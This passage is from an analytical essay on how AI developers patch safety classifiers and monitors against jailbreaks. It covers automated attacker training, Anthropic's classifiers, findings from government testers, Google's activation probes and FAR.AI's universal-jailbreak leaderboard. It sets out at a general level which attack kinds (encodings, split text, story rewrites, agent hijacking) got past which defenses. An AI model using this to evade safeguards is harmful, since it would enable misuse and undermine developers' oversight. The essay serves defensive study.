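The version with fixed attacks used all 200 strategies, so a shorter list of attacks does not explain its lower score. Aiming the same strategies at the current filter added 2.9 percentage points, and letting the strategies evolve added another 2.5. But about half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard came from ordinary training on fixed attacks.

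A harder test used families of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. As the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 26%. When the pool stayed at 50, the rate fell only to 49%. The cycle therefore made the filter better at blocking types of attack it wasn't trained on, though about a quarter of them still succeeded.

The filter's training also included harmless prompts in the same disguises. Without them, it let through 59% of harmless requests on one difficult test, down from 80%. Like the paired examples in HaloGuard, these prompts keep the filter from blocking a request just because it is disguised.

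The attacking program collected new strategies from public sources as well as inventing its own. When Qi and colleagues removed the public sources, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%. Much of what the program found therefore came from people who had published their jailbreaks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar cycle for a filter in commercial use. The system monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the filter doesn't yet cover, and it retrains the filter after confirming either kind of failure. A search for new forms of jailbreak would not reveal the missing subjects, because they are gaps in the definition of harm.

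OpenAI has run the largest experiment of this type. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model through self-play, in which the attacker and defenders improve by competing. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original task. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, and OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

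In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender first, and a model that kept learning. The learning attacker produced the defender most robust to attacks held out from training, and did so fastest. When early versions of this attacker faced only one defender, they tended to settle on a narrow class of attack, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model had in 2022. Training the attacker against several defenders with different weaknesses corrected this.

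For GPT-5.6, the team trained on the weaker half of the attacker's successful attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held out whole data sets and one area of use, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89% of attacks across these tests. In a separate exercise with unfamiliar scenarios, the attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time.

These are the best results so far for the idea that an attack-and-patch cycle can generalize, but they mostly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say the attacker had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages. The 4% exercise used new scenarios, but the attacker was the same one used to train GPT-5.6. After the team corrected a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a collection written by people. However, those people had written their attacks for earlier models and had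 no chance to revise them.

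## What deployment documents and outside tests show

Anthropic first deployed constitutional classifiers in a product in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The classifiers were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections the company requires for any model that can give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that it had this ability, though the company had not established that it did. Published records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google partly show which safeguards the companies planned and which they changed after someone bypassed them.

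### A plan that included patching

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added the protections early to have them ready before a model clearly needed them and to start finding and correcting their faults.

Anthropic's policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model, but left room for interpretation. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, explains how the company turned this into a target. Anthropic judged that nobody could calculate the risk with confidence, so it undertook to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way.

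At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers reviewed conversations afterward, and outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Vetted customers could apply for exemptions. A bounty program paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works out to $520 an hour if a skilled red-teamer needed 50 hours to find one.

Anthropic also expected to patch the classifiers with small changes within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, and allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new technique or architecture. It adopted Peng and colleagues' jailbreak proliferation method for the quick patches.

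To test this method, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them in half by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, then tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though putting it into production could add days. The false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

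This test was more realistic than Peng and colleagues' benchmark because it used people's attacks in the order they made them. But the later attackers were still responding to the old classifier, and nobody had a chance to attack the new one.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, and it was prepared to release a model on that basis. It considered this acceptable partly because it expected jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, and partly because a weapons project would need help over a much longer period.

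The same document lists classifiers that read a model's internals among the measures Anthropic might add if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to patch. Anthropic published its probe-based system eight months later. This supports the view that the idea for the probe existed before there was a use for it.

Some safeguards began with experts' knowledge of a hazard. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear subjects, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and already running on Claude's traffic. Like the biology classifier, it required somebody to decide which information was dangerous, which cannot be determined from a collection of jailbreaks.

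### What government testers changed

On the same day in September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the British and American institutes. Both describe specific weaknesses and how they responded, so readers can distinguish local fixes from larger changes.

| Weakness the testers found | Developer's response | Extent of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection against Anthropic's early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses | Local fix |
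| Ciphers and character substitutions that hid requests from the classifiers | Improved detection across types of encoding | Broader change to detection |
| Harmful text split into innocent-looking parts | Made targeted improvements to the filters | Local fix |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded the whole interaction | Restructured the safeguards | Change of architecture |
| A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Began using it to improve the safeguards | Not disclosed |
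| Universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors | Improved the monitors and measured them against these attacks | Improvement to existing monitors |
| Ways to get material in or out of OpenAI's products without triggering moderation | Changed the product's configuration | Local fix |
| Two software flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Fixed them within one business day | Local fix |

Only one of the eight responses was openly an architectural change. The split-text attacks probably contributed to another, since Anthropic later redesigned its classifiers to judge both sides of an exchange. A local fix can therefore be temporary while the developer looks for a more general one for the same weakness.

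The flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, show how separate protections can fail together. The American testers first thought the product's other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. It was a failure of conventional security as much as of the model, and a better harmful-content classifier would not necessarily have fixed it.

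OpenAI screens biology conversations in two stages, starting with a check of the topic, and its monitoring models reason before they reach a verdict. None of the changes OpenAI describes replaced this design. But the British institute began testing prototypes in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, so a safeguard present at launch could already contain several patches and was not necessarily designed without help from attackers.

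By the end of testing, according to OpenAI, the British testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and set off many moderation flags while doing so. They concluded that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. OpenAI had switched off bans to make testing easier, so the testers inferred this from the number of flags. Bans matter to the defense because an attack that takes thousands of attempts may be impractical for someone who loses the account after a few dozen.

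In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that succeeded against leading classifiers. After an earlier automated jailbreak by the same testers, Anthropic had said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Cost was the main reason Google DeepMind began working on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Using a second language model of similar ability to check every request could double the cost of running Gemini, whereas a probe adds very little.

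Existing probes often failed when a harmful request was a small part of a very long input. A simple linear probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ s_t

Here n is the number of tokens and s_t is the score for token t. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token input score 5, and the other 990 score −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the probe classifies the whole input as harmless. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, which can dilute the signal much further.

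Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which is 5 in the example if the weights are equal. The rolling average came from McKenzie and colleagues' work on probes, and the weighting came from the attention probe, an existing design.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
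|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Preferred probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design almost solved the problem of long inputs but hardly helped with attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues call these rewritten attacks "adaptive red teaming", although they made the final set in a single step. They had tried revising each attack in response to the model's behavior, but this did not work significantly better. A persistent human attacker might do better. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

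Training an ordinary attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got similar overall accuracy from the new designs without those extra resources. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for probe designs, and one of the designs it found performed about as well as the preferred probe.

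When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wanted to almost never interrupt ordinary users. Combining a probe with a language model helped, as it did in Anthropic's second system. When the probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate fell below that of either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

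These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The paper attributes the new designs to long inputs and computing costs, and does not mention a particular break that prompted them. Prior research on probes supplied the basic method, and experiments with realistic traffic determined the details.

### What developers leave out

These accounts all come from companies that decide what to disclose. Anthropic presents its five findings as examples. OpenAI mentions more than a dozen vulnerability reports but describes only a few of the repairs. Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also omits details, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections.

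The government institutes add little independent detail. In September 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the testing had led to security improvements but referred readers to the companies' posts for specifics. The UK AISI did the same.

Developers may patch an attack without publishing anything about it. Outsiders might notice that the attack has stopped working, but they usually cannot tell whether the developer fixed it specifically, retrained the model for another reason or changed a general threshold. Research that started from an idea can also go unpublished. Still, the published record probably omits more patches than ideas, because companies have scientific and commercial reasons to publish a new method and security reasons to say little about a particular weakness.

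### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Outside tests avoid part of this problem because they measure a product's behavior without relying on its developer's description. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026.

The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and adapted them because it expected developers to have patched the widely shared versions. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

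The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team tested those that passed on the domain's full set of 72 requests and counted any that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
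|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker systems. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Each system's weakest domains were much the same in both searches, so the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random testing could also find.

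The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. In a check against human judgments, the automated graders missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests might score only about 69% and fall below the threshold.

The two zeros are impressive, but many working attacks could remain undiscovered. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no working ones about 5% of the time, and 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 jailbreaks. The dollar figures are also limited, since they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches the same way.

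The test also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, including the British institute's automated attack from February. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this makes the test a minimum bar. Since adaptive attacks have broken many defenses that resisted fixed ones, the leaderboard is more useful for identifying weak systems than for measuring how strong the best ones are.

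Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate. In 2025 Anthropic was somewhat reassured by evidence that jailbreaks make a model less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve. If that finding holds, developers will have to rely more on preventing and detecting jailbreaks.

The results also provide some evidence about patching. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found at least a comparable number in the newer model. This suggests a defense aimed at biology, though the test cannot show whether xAI added a filter or changed the model's training. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after Anthropic strengthened its cyber classifier, so the score is for the patched system.

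### Has practice become principle?

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on its test. Under the standard, developers should prevent known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because more than one developer already uses defenses that can meet the standard.

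They recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', and testing attacks in combination. They say the strongest systems came from more than a year of repeated work on layered defenses, so the recommendations generalize from that experience.

They also give reasons why some of these defenses should work against new attacks. A model's private reasoning does not have to follow a user's instructions about style, so it may be harder to disguise than the final answer. Like Anthropic, they expect activations to be harder to manipulate than text. These principles are plausible, but the leaderboard does not test them, because FAR.AI attacked each complete system through its public interface and could not see which layer had stopped an attack. Using one recommended component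 is also not enough, since Google uses probes in Gemini and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed.

According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, the organization had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with the two successful developers to reduce the risks. Their later models may also have done well partly because FAR.AI had already helped fix weaknesses of the kind it tests for. The protection is still real, but it might be less effective against attackers who use different methods.

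So far, the standard is an agreed minimum for engineering practice, without a theory of which layers are necessary. FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks and defenses change, and may add adaptive attacks. Because the standard's requirements come from existing products, it can bring weaker developers up to the leaders' level but can't be used to determine whether the leaders are safe enough.

### The dispute over Fable 5

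In June 2026, the US government had to decide whether one reported bypass made Fable 5 unfit for public use. Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstruct the events in a Politico article, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, relying mainly on officials who spoke anonymously. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with the White House two days after the model's release. The next day, officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

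Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not pose the same risk as a jailbreak that removed all the model's safeguards. The officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and were not persuaded. They urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then imposed the export controls that led the company to suspend it.

Anthropic said that requiring every developer to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official's complaint that the company had not taken requests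 for fixes seriously enough.

The disagreement was over whether this bypass was serious enough to need immediate repair, and who should decide that. Neither complaint amounts to a demand that Anthropic block every possible jailbreak before release.

The public evidence on the seriousness of the bypass favors Anthropic. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid, told The Atlantic that the model was "working as intended" for defensive work, as quoted by Willison (2026). However, the National Security Agency's assessment is not public, and most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic or someone it showed the report to.

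Anthropic said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually, although testers had spent thousands of hours on the model before its release without finding one. It compared jailbreaks to the vulnerabilities that ordinary software always has, and did not cite any of the theorists' impossibility results. It had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks, although this harmed its relations with those customers.

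The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained its improved classifier, even though the classifier still does not stop the reported technique every time. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the system that other officials had considered unsafe to leave on the market.

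The dispute also produced an attempt to define how much a jailbreak matters. The Miami Herald, citing Politico, reported that the White House and Anthropic had begun drafting a joint risk framework by June 18. Anthropic then proposed an industry scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what a user could do with existing tools
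- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the third, because Moussouris described ordinary requests followed by some manual steps. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.
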